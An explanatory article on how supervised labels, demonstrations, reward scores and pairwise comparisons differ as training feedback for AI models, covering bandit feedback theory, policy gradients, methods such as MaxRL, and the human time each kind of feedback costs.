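# Supervised labels and reward feedback on outputs in the training of AI agents

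## What is a label, and what is a reward for an input-output pair?

Machine learning is a way of building software that improves from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote out in full. Much of that data is feedback from people, who can either supply the right output for an input or judge an output the system produced. Training on right outputs is supervised learning, and training on judgements of the system's own outputs is usually reinforcement learning. Companies that build chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) use both, usually on the same model, one after the other.

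Whether a label or a reward is available depends on the task. People read handwriting easily but cannot explain how, so they can give examples but no rules. Very few people can play chess at master level or run a national power grid, but people can still score an attempt. Barto and Dietterich use these cases in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* to distinguish tasks suited to supervised learning from those suited to reinforcement learning.

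### Ten classes

A label is the correct output for an input, and it may come from a person or from a record. For example, a program might sort photographs into ten classes, including horse, dog and ship. The photograph is the input, written x, and the class that the program returns is the output, y. If a person looks at a photograph and writes "horse", that word is the photograph's label.

Training also needs a loss function, which is a rule for how bad a wrong output is. For classes, the usual rule is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 when the output matches the label and 1 when it does not. The label and the rule together determine the loss of all ten outputs, which is 0 for "horse" and 1 for each of the other nine. The person did not have to see the program's answer to provide the label, and the same label can be used later for a different program. Labels that are numbers also determine the loss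 of every possible output. For example, if a bank predicts the profit from a credit card customer, uses the squared error as its loss, and records an actual profit of 100, then a prediction of 90 has a loss of 100 and a prediction of 70 has a loss of 900.

Now suppose the program answers first and says "dog". The person, who sees both the photograph and the answer, gives a score of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, which here is 0. This score is a reward, a number r(x, y) that measures how good one particular output y is for one particular input x. It rules out "dog" but leaves nine other candidates. In the worst case, the person would have to reject nine answers to the same photograph before only "horse" remained. A score of 1 would have given the same information as the label, because only one class can be right.

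The technical name for this is bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who plays one of several machines learns what that machine pays and nothing about the others. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) studies the general form of the photograph problem, in which there are K classes and the algorithm observes only whether its prediction was correct.

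A person can write labels before any program exists, but rewards can be given only once there are outputs to judge, so the program has to try things, including some that turn out badly. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in a place with poor coverage. The signal bars show how good the reception is where the caller is standing, but not where it would be better. The caller also can't recognise the best spot on arrival, because that requires comparing it with all the others, which means visiting some worse ones. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory, by contrast, recognises it on sight and can stop searching.

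Anyone who has labels can turn them into rewards by scoring outputs against them, with a smaller loss counting as a larger reward. Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do so, because it makes an easy problem harder. They find no general method for turning rewards into labels, since the outputs already tried and scored may not include the best one.

A reward can be more detailed than right or wrong, and it need not come from a person. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward as an absolute evaluation of a single output, independent of any other output. In its example, a formula scores a simulated robot that has to move forward. The formula adds points for progress and for staying in a healthy state, and also accounts for how much effort the robot spends and how hard it hits the ground. The person or system that judges an output is called the evaluator.

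### 10^2500 answers

With a language model, the input can be a question instead of a photograph, and the output is free text instead of one of ten classes. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500, or 10^2500, possible answers of 500 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the acceptable ones are still far too many to list. If 50 positions in one good answer allow a free choice between two synonyms, that answer alone has 2^50 variants, about a quadrillion.

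The label for a task of this kind is a complete answer written by a person, called a demonstration. Ji and colleagues list labels and demonstrations as separate types of feedback, keeping "demonstration" for the recorded behaviour of an expert, but in both cases a person supplies a correct output for an input.

The label "horse" rules out the other nine classes, but in a larger task, such as writing an answer, a label doesn't rule out any other output. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical theory around this fact. In its setting, every input has a set of correct outputs. For example, a theorem can have many proofs, many programs can meet one specification, and a chess position may have several winning moves. A demonstration shows the learner only one output from the set. With bandit feedback, the learner proposes an output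 and learns only whether it is correct, for example from a proof checker.

So for long outputs, one label no longer determines how wrong every other output is, but training on demonstrations proceeds as if it did. It raises the probability of the demonstrated text, and because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other texts falls by the same amount, which can make good alternatives less probable.

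The change of scale is a problem for rewards too. A low score now rules out only one text out of 10^2500, so elimination, which would have solved the photograph problem after nine rounds, is not feasible. Scores are still useful for two reasons. A model generalises, so a low score for one rude answer also makes similar answers less likely. Training also starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of writing and puts most of its probability on readable sentences.

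Another kind of judgement is the comparison, which records which of two outputs for the same input is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The input is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. The answer from Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, was Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was correct as of its last update and advice to check recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The table shows this comparison alongside the other kinds of feedback; the score in it is invented.

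| Feedback | What the person sees | What the person gives |
|---|---|---|
| Label | a photograph | "horse" |
| Demonstration | the question about the president | an answer written from scratch |
| Reward | the question and the answer "Jacob Zuma" | a number, say 2 out of 10 |
| Comparison | the question and both answers | "GPT-4's answer is better" |

A comparison records which of two answers is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. Ji and colleagues repeat an example of the harm this can do. Action A is always worth 1. Action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. Someone who compares outcomes one pair at a time will prefer A in 60% of cases, although B is worth 4 on average.

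### The model in training

The model that receives this feedback is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. The term comes from control problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The input is the current temperature, the output is "heater on" or "heater off", and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off at or above 70°F. A language model is also a policy, but its outputs are texts.

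Supervised fine-tuning further trains a pretrained model to make given demonstrations more probable. A pretrained model has already learned to predict the next token on a very large collection of text. It continues a document but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. A model that had been through all the later stages of training gave a two-sentence answer and stopped. Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first of those stages, and it teaches the question-and-answer format through examples.

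In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own outputs, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Supervised fine-tuning trains on a given answer token by token, whereas a chatbot's reward usually applies to the whole answer. Lambert points out that this makes the problem simpler than classical reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the situation for the next one. For a chatbot, each episode consists of one question and one answer, and the next question comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote.

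Training on supervised labels usually comes before training on rewards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, describes supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations as one way to make a pretrained model behave as wanted. It then gives two reasons to go on to train with ratings of the model's own outputs: demonstrations are somewhat costly, and they contain no information about how different responses compare.

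Reinforcement learning needs scores faster than people can give them. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements to predict the reward of new outputs, and train the policy on its predictions. The reward model is itself trained by supervised learning. Its inputs are question-answer pairs, and Liu and colleagues describe the human preferences as its labels. This use of "label" often causes confusion in the literature, because a "preference label" is a judgement and not a correct output.

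An agent's output is a course of action, and a trajectory is the record of everything the agent observed and did on one task, in order. An agent that books a train ticket observes a web page, clicks, observes the next page, and so on until it has paid or given up. A demonstration of the task is a trajectory that a person recorded. A demonstration can also start out as a video. Ji and colleagues describe one of an expert grasping an object, to which annotators add the state and action of a robot hand for every frame. A reward can apply to the whole trajectory or to a single step.

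### The backflip of 2017

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from human judgements back to TAMER, a 2009 system that learned from rewards given by a human trainer, and to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The approach entered deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work on much harder tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Researchers now often cite that paper as the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback, although, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, it used the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning.

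The team wanted to teach behaviours that people find hard to demonstrate, such as how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. It is also hard to write a formula that rewards only the right motion. A person could in principle score everything the robot does, but they would have to score hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, because reinforcement learning systems of the time needed that much.

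In their method, the policy acted in a simulator and learned to maximise the reward that a reward model predicted. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model learned from these choices, and the policy learned from the updated reward model. The policy's training, the person's comparisons and the reward model's training ran in parallel. Each response took the person three to five seconds on average, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the agent did.

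The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. In its post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify" and reported that the robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, based on backward rotation and height. The robot that learned from the formula also flipped, but much less elegantly.

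Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent, so that they could compare learning from human judgement with learning from the reward itself. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score, because the people comparing clips gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. The time people spent comparing clips ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. These results call for some caution because every result with real human feedback comes from a single training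 run, and the researchers themselves judged the backflip.

From 2019, researchers applied the same loop to language models, first in small experiments and then in work on summarisation and following instructions. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it named reinforcement learning from human feedback as the training method.

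## How much does a learner get from each kind of feedback?

Training changes a model's parameters a little after each piece of feedback, so we can compare a label with a reward by calculating the change each one causes. In a small example, a model chooses between four outputs. It gives each output i a number called a logit, written z_i, and the softmax function turns the four logits into probabilities: p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + e^(z_4)). Raising one logit makes its output more probable and the other three less probable. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third output is correct.

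### Two gradients

Supervised training on a label y* raises log p(y*|x), the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct output. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes, one for each number that training can change, and a small step along the gradient raises the quantity fastest. Here log p_3 equals z_3 minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, so its slope is 1 − p_3 for the third logit and −p_j for each of the others. A training step on the label therefore changes the four logits by (−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1) times a small step size.

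With a reward, the model draws an output, and the evaluator gives it 1 if it is the third and 0 otherwise, without supplying y*. Training raises the expected reward, which is the average over everything the model might draw. Here that is p_3, or 0.2. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm (∇p = p ∇log p), so the gradient of the expected reward is 0.2 × (−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1) = (−0.08, −0.06, +0.16, −0.02). It points in the same direction as the label's update and is a fifth as long.

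The learner cannot compute this vector without being given the correct output, but it can estimate the vector from its own attempts. Applying the same identity to every output gives the policy gradient, ∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) ∇log p(y|x)], where E is the average over the model's outputs. The learner draws an output, computes the change that would make this output more probable, and multiplies that change by the reward. In the example, on average, four attempts in five score 0 and change nothing, and the other one produces exactly the label's update.

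Most implementations subtract a baseline b from the reward and multiply by r − b instead. Course material from McGill University (2023) and the University of Edinburgh uses the running average of all rewards as the baseline, so an output becomes more probable only if it did better than usual. The subtraction leaves the average update as it was, because the changes ∇log p(y|x), weighted by the probability of each output, add up to zero. It does alter the single updates. With b = 0.2, the four possible attempts have these effects:

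| Output drawn | Chance | r − b | Change to the four logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.4 | −0.2 | (−0.12, +0.06, +0.04, +0.02) |
| second | 0.3 | −0.2 | (+0.08, −0.14, +0.04, +0.02) |
| third | 0.2 | +0.8 | (−0.32, −0.24, +0.64, −0.08) |
| fourth | 0.1 | −0.2 | (+0.08, +0.06, +0.04, −0.18) |
| average | | | (−0.08, −0.06, +0.16, −0.02) |

With the baseline, failures also change the logits. When the first output fails, the logits of the other three rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the second output, which is also wrong, gains more than the correct one. The baseline still helps by reducing the variance of the estimate. For the third logit, the variance of a single update falls from about 0.10 to 0.06.

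### One in a million

The factor of 0.2 is the model's chance of success. For a hard question, that chance might be one in a million. A label would still move the correct logit by 0.999999, but the expected reward update would be about a million times smaller. The model would need a million attempts on average to get its first success. Until then, every reward and the average reward would be 0, so the model would not change.

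The difference can also be measured in bits. A label to which the model gave a probability of one in a million carries about 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the average is about 0.00002 bits. This is a good reason to train on demonstrations until the model succeeds occasionally, and then introduce rewards.

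For a single question, the two gradients differ only by the factor p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) uses this to change how rewards train a model. The method applies to tasks with a checkable result, such as a maths problem with a known final answer. The final answer is a label, but the model reaches it through a chain of reasoning that nobody has written out, and the probability p of that answer is a sum over all the chains that lead to it. That sum has too many terms to compute, so developers sample some chains and reward the ones that end correctly, which trains the model on ∇p. Training on the label directly would use ∇log p, which is ∇p divided by p.

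Their method, MaxRL, restores the division. When the model makes N attempts at a question and K succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides the sum by N, while MaxRL divides it by K. In the four-output example, if two of ten attempts succeeded, the ordinary rule would give two tenths of the label's update and MaxRL would give all of it.

If every attempt fails, MaxRL has nothing to divide, so it only approximates the label's gradient. The closeness of the approximation follows from the series log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …], in which (1−p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the first term, and MaxRL with N attempts keeps the first N terms. More attempts therefore bring MaxRL's training goal closer to that of a label, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce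 noise. The table shows how much weight each method puts on ∇p for questions of different difficulty. It includes GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The GRPO column assumes a very large number of attempts.

| Chance of success | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
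| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

GRPO gives more weight to a question that the model nearly always gets right than to one it gets right a fifth of the time, which seems hard to justify. MaxRL's weights are close to a supervised label's on moderately difficult questions but fall below them on very hard ones. If the model gets a question right once in a million tries, MaxRL with 16 attempts gives it a weight of 16, while the label gives it a weight of a million. MaxRL makes better use of a rare success when one occurs, but it doesn't make the attempts more likely to include one.

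The cleanest test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the researchers could compare each method with the exact gradient from the labels. The plain policy gradient with a baseline made almost no progress, even with many attempts per photograph, because the classifier was so rarely right at the start. MaxRL started with equally few successes, but with enough attempts it came close to ordinary training on labels. On a million generated mazes, a small model trained using MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat one trained with 128 attempts using RLOO, a policy-gradient method without the division. On GSM8K, a fixed set of school maths problems, MaxRL was slower at first but overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data. With language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. So far, MaxRL works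 only with rewards of 0 or 1.

More weight on hard questions is not always better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) describes a family of methods that weight each question by p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 matches the label's gradient, and larger values favour hard questions more. With few attempts per question, a hard question often yields a single lucky success, and a large weight amplifies whatever was accidental about that success. The best γ depends on this noise and on how the developer measures success, and it can be below 1. Zheng supports the argument with proofs and a stylised example, not with training runs.

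### The price of right and wrong

Gradients describe a single update, but learning theorists have also studied how many more examples a learner needs, or how many more mistakes it makes, when it gets bandit feedback instead of labels. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) uses web advertising as its motivating example, where the only feedback is whether a user clicks on the ad shown.

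Suppose that a learner has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is never wrong, and that it always gives the most common answer among the remaining rules. With labels, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because the rules that predicted the true label cannot outnumber those that gave the learner's answer. The learner therefore makes at most log2|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules in the list. With bandit feedback, a mistake eliminates only the rules that gave the learner's wrong answer. If there are k classes, these are at least 1/k of the remaining rules, and Kakade and colleagues derive a limit of k ln|H| mistakes. For 1,024 rules and ten classes, the limits are 10 mistakes with labels and 69 with bandit feedback.

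The factor of roughly k holds in general. Daniely and Halbertal (2013) proved in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* that when some rule in the learner's set labels every example correctly, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8k log k, and that for some sets of rules the factor is at least (k − 1)/2. If the examples arrive at random, about k times as many are enough, because the learner can guess one of the k classes at random for each example. A correct guess, which happens about once in k times, reveals the label, so the learner can keep only those examples and train on them as it would with supervised labels.

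Kakade and colleagues also built a practical algorithm, the Banditron. It adapts the Perceptron, a simple classifier from 1958, to bandit feedback. The Banditron usually gives its best guess, but on a small share of examples it picks a class at random. It makes a larger update when a correct guess was less likely, so that its average update equals the Perceptron's. On 673,768 Reuters news documents in four classes, the Perceptron, which saw the labels, ended with an error rate of 5.3%, and the Banditron with 16.3%. Some of that gap probably comes from the random guesses themselves, which made up 5% of the Banditron's answers. On artificial data in which 5% of the labels were wrong, the gap was smaller, with error rates of 10% for the Perceptron and 13% for the Banditron.

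Later theory suggests that this is not a coincidence, and that the disadvantage of reward feedback shrinks when no rule is perfect. Daniely and Halbertal had already found a factor of about √k for that case. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) then studied how many examples a learner needs to come within ε of the best available rule. Earlier bounds grew as k/ε², while the new bound grows as 1/ε² plus a term that depends on k but not on ε. That term covers the examples used to explore the classes. When the learner needs high accuracy, most of the total is the 1/ε² examples that it would need even with labels.

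The number of candidate rules matters too. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* bounds the number of extra mistakes a learner makes compared with the best rule. With 10,000 classes, a million rounds and 1,000 candidate rules, the bound is in the order of 2,000 extra mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the older bound was in the order of 100,000. For very large sets of rules, however, the older bound is the best possible. A neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, so the improvement may have little relevance to language models.

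A learner can also improve on random guessing by narrowing the list of possible classes. In the method from *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the learner guesses among all k classes until it can predict a list half as long that still contains the right class. It then guesses only within that list, and repeats the process until one class is left. Each round needs fewer examples than the one before because the list is shorter. The paper shows that, when a perfect rule exists, the number of examples this method needs is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. That number depends on how many alternatives the rules allow for each input, added up over the inputs, so classes that no rule would predict add almost nothing to it.

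These figures are numbers of examples, not hours of work. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues point out that a person can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" much faster than they can find the right entry in a long list of categories. If ten such questions take less time than one label, bandit feedback takes less work even when it requires ten times as many examples. Sometimes labels cannot be obtained at all. In a trial of drugs against an unknown virus, doctors can observe whether the drug they gave a patient worked, but not which drug would have worked.

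### One score for 500 tokens

The difference between the two kinds of feedback grows with the length of the output. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens: log p(y_1|x) + log p(y_2|x, y_1) + …. A 500-token demonstration therefore provides 500 updates like the label's in the four-output example, each with its own correct next token. A score for a 500-token output is a single number, and the policy gradient multiplies the changes at all 500 positions by that number.

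For example, suppose that solving a problem takes a choice of method and then a calculation, and that the model gets each right half the time, independently. The answer scores 1 only if both are right, so the average reward is 0.25, which is also the baseline. When the model picks the right method, the multiplier is +0.75 if the calculation is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. When it picks the wrong method, the multiplier is always −0.25. A single failed attempt doesn't show whether the method or the calculation was at fault, so training makes both less probable. Over many attempts, the multiplier averages +0.25 for the right method and −0.25 for the wrong one, so training eventually favors the right method. This takes more attempts when an answer contains more such choices, and the problem is larger still for an agent that performs hundreds of actions before receiving a score.

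The policy gradient treats tokens differently to some extent. Where the model gave the token it produced a probability of at least 99%, that token's logit changes by at most 0.01 times the multiplier, so most of the credit or blame goes to positions where more than one token was likely. But it goes to all of those positions, including the ones that made no difference to the score.

### The writer's choices

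Many of the demonstration's 500 updates have nothing to do with quality. If an answer has 50 free choices between two synonyms, 50 bits of the demonstration record only which synonyms the writer picked. Training on likelihood treats those tokens the same way as the tokens that make the answer correct.

In the four-output example, suppose the fourth output is also correct. A label for the third output still moves the logits by (−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1), which makes the fourth less probable. The expected reward is now 0.3, and its gradient is (−0.12, −0.09, +0.14, +0.07), which raises the logits of both correct outputs.

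Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study how well a learner can do when it sees one correct answer per question and gets no feedback on its own answers. Any guarantee about its performance has to assume that something is simple, because otherwise the demonstrations would imply nothing about new questions. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is simple, meaning that it follows one of a limited set of policies, Π. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward is simple, meaning that one of a limited set of rules, R, determines which answers are correct. The demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way. In mathematics, for example, the learner needs a model of what makes a solution correct, but not of how particular students write theirs.

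If the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a simple reward is a weaker assumption than assuming a simple demonstrator. A short list of possible demonstrators can be turned into an equally short list of rewards by counting an answer as correct whenever that demonstrator could have given it. But even a single reward can be compatible with a huge number of demonstrators. For example, with 100 questions that have three correct answers each, a demonstrator might answer each question by choosing evenly from some nonempty subset of its correct answers. There are seven such subsets per question, so one reward is compatible with 7^100 demonstrators of this kind, more than 10^84.

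Under this assumption, maximising likelihood can fail even with two rules and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the first rule, only 0 is ever correct, and under the second, both answers always are. If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is a 0, which is also correct under the second rule, so no number of demonstrations can rule out the second rule. A policy that repeats the demonstrated answers and gives 1 to every question it has not seen fits the data as well as any policy can, but it is nearly always wrong if most questions are new. The learner could easily avoid this by always answering 0, which is correct under both rules.

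That failure depends on a very flexible set of policies, so Joshi and colleagues also try a small set, in which each policy chooses evenly among all the answers that one rule accepts. This can fail too. Suppose that a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 11 and a false rule accepts 10. The demonstrator always gives the one answer that both rules accept. That answer has a probability of 1/10 under the false rule's policy and 1/11 under the true rule's. Maximising likelihood therefore selects the false rule, whose policy is right one time in ten.

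These worst cases show that a high likelihood does not guarantee good answers, but they do not show that supervised fine-tuning fails in practice. A neural network trained only on examples with the answer 0 would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question.

Joshi and colleagues then give a learner that does come with a guarantee. It keeps a weight for every rule in R, starting at 1. For each new question, it gives the answer with the largest total weight of rules that accept it. Then it sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

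- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to 0.
- A rule that accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer keeps its weight.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles.

The doubling works even though the learner never finds out whether its answer was wrong, because the total weight can never increase. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the rules that double have no more total weight than the rules that drop to 0. The true rule always accepts the demonstration, and its weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M. The total started at |R| and has not grown, so 2^M is at most |R|, and M is at most log2|R|. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it sees and however many correct answers each question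 has. A simple majority vote without the doubling can make about 500.

To be wrong on no more than a share ε of new questions, the learner needs on the order of log|R|/ε demonstrations. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner can still come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, but it may need on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations. These numbers stay manageable because log|R| is at most 32N when the reward models in R have N parameters of 32 bits each.

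This is still far from a practical training method for language models, because the learner would have to keep a weight for every possible setting of a reward model and search all possible texts for the one with the most weight. The result is about how much information demonstrations contain, and it shows that a learner can use them to find out what is correct without learning to imitate the writer. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, the learner needs no demonstrations to answer well, but if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations would be enough to reproduce the writer's habits.

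### Two answers instead of one

A learner needs many demonstrations from an imperfect demonstrator because it has to work out what the demonstrator gets right more often than not. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) show in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that if the learner can give two or more answers per question and only the best one counts, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², no matter how poor the demonstrator is.

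Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% for ε = 0.01. A learner that can give only one answer has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. This is as hard as detecting that a coin lands heads 52% of the time, and takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. If the learner can give two answers, it gives both a and b, so its answers always include the correct one.

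Allowing k answers also reduces the dependence on the number of rules from log|R| to log|R|/log k. Joshi and colleagues found this for perfect demonstrators, and Chakraborty and Ma extend it to all others. The reduction can disappear if a single policy has to do well under every rule in R at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

The theorem assumes that someone can pick out the best answer. This is easy for a program with tests or a proof with a checker. In other cases a person has to compare the answers, so the learner needs fewer demonstrations but more human judgments.

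### Long tasks

Imitation has a reputation for failing on long tasks. A learner that strays a little from what the expert did can reach a situation no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes and strays further. In the standard analysis, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the number of steps.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this is too pessimistic. It analyses behaviour cloning, or supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions, with the logarithmic loss that language models already use. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the expert's policy is in the set Π of policies the learner can represent, and that the total reward for a task lies between 0 and a number R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner given n demonstrations falls short of the expert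 by at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. The number of steps does not appear in this bound, so with a million possible policies, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the learner within 0.1 of the expert whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

The proof uses whole trajectories instead of single steps. The learner and the expert have the same history until the learner first does something the expert would not have done. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the learner's path as along the expert's, which the demonstrations cover. The learner loses nothing unless they disagree, and then it loses at most R in total, even if more mistakes follow the first.

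The number of demonstrations needed can still depend on the number of steps, depending on the assumptions. If every step earns a reward of up to 1, R grows with the length of the task, and so does the number of demonstrations needed. Π also grows if the learner uses separate parameters for each step, but language models avoid this because they use the same parameters for every token. An expert who varies their behaviour is harder to learn from, and the shortfall may then shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

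Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider. In both, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the task's length. The results of a simplified text-generation experiment mostly matched the theory but were less clear-cut. The researchers also proved that having the expert comment on the learner's own attempts, a common remedy for straying, cannot reduce the number of demonstrations needed in general, although it can for some kinds of policies.

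Joshi and colleagues accept this guarantee but doubt that its main assumption holds for written answers. The experts in the robot and Atari experiments were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and another model can plausibly represent such a policy. Answers written by hundreds of people, each with their own style, are much harder to describe with a small Π. If the model cannot represent how those people write, the guarantee weakens, even if all their answers are correct.

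## Why is a full desired output often impractical to ask for?

A demonstration contains far more information than a score, but it usually takes more work to produce. A long answer takes a person longer to write than to judge, and for some tasks nobody available can write a good one. Demonstrations are also uneven because people write differently. And the best answer to train on can depend on what the model already knows, which the writer can't see.

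### What 60 hours buys

The most detailed timings come from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), for which OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise whole novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so the researchers divided each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised those summaries in groups, and repeated this until one summary was left. People gave feedback on one step at a time, either by writing the summary themselves or by comparing two of the model's summaries.

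Readers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage from the book, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a comparison 4. But someone who has read a passage once can compare three summaries of it with each other, which gives three comparisons and should cut the time per comparison to 2.3 minutes. The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the reader had to take in only three summaries instead of the six in three separate pairs. The researchers also briefly tried to collect several demonstrations per reading, but stopped because the summaries were very similar.

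The table shows what 60 hours of work would produce at these speeds. The last row covers summarising a book without dividing it, which took more than 12 hours of reading on average and more than an hour of writing.

| Feedback | Time for each | Number in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary of a passage | 6.5 minutes | about 550 |
| Comparison, one per reading | 4 minutes | 900 |
| Comparison, three per reading | 1.8 minutes | 2,000 |
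| Written summary of a whole book | 13 hours | 4 |

Measured in bits, the comparisons appear much less informative than demonstrations. Three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, so the three comparisons among them carry at most log2(6), or about 2.58 bits. The 2,000 comparisons therefore carry at most about 1,700 bits in total, while Wu and colleagues estimate that a single demonstration potentially carries thousands.

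Comparisons nevertheless helped train better models. Wu and colleagues tested this with a 6-billion-parameter model on passages from the openings of books, and the same people supplied the demonstrations and the comparisons. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 of each did about as well as imitation of 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did clearly better than imitation of 20,000. At the speeds above, people would need about 2,170 hours to supply the 20,000 demonstrations and about 1,380 hours, or 36% less, to supply 10,000 of each.

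Most of the information in a demonstration is probably about the writer's wording, and a model that already writes fluent summaries gains little from more examples of wording, whereas the comparisons concerned mistakes that the model was still making. But every reinforcement learning run in this test started from a model that had already imitated thousands of demonstrations. The result shows that comparisons are the better data to collect after that point, though a developer may still need demonstrations at the start.

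Judging a summary of a whole book takes almost as long as writing one if the judge reads the book for that summary alone, because the reading takes 12 hours and the writing only one. Judging takes much less time per summary when the judge rates many summaries after one reading. In the final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated at least 18 summaries of it by different versions of the model, which reduced the reading time to 40 minutes or less per summary.

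During training, people who judged a summary of several chapters read the model's summaries of those chapters instead of the chapters themselves. This made each piece of feedback more than 50 times cheaper, but the judges could miss errors in the chapter summaries. For example, when someone asks for the heroine's hand in *Pride and Prejudice*, the model took this as a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance.

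*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks from OpenAI, contains 1,320 assignments collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to grade a finished piece. In 60 hours, an expert could complete about nine of these tasks or grade 33 attempts.

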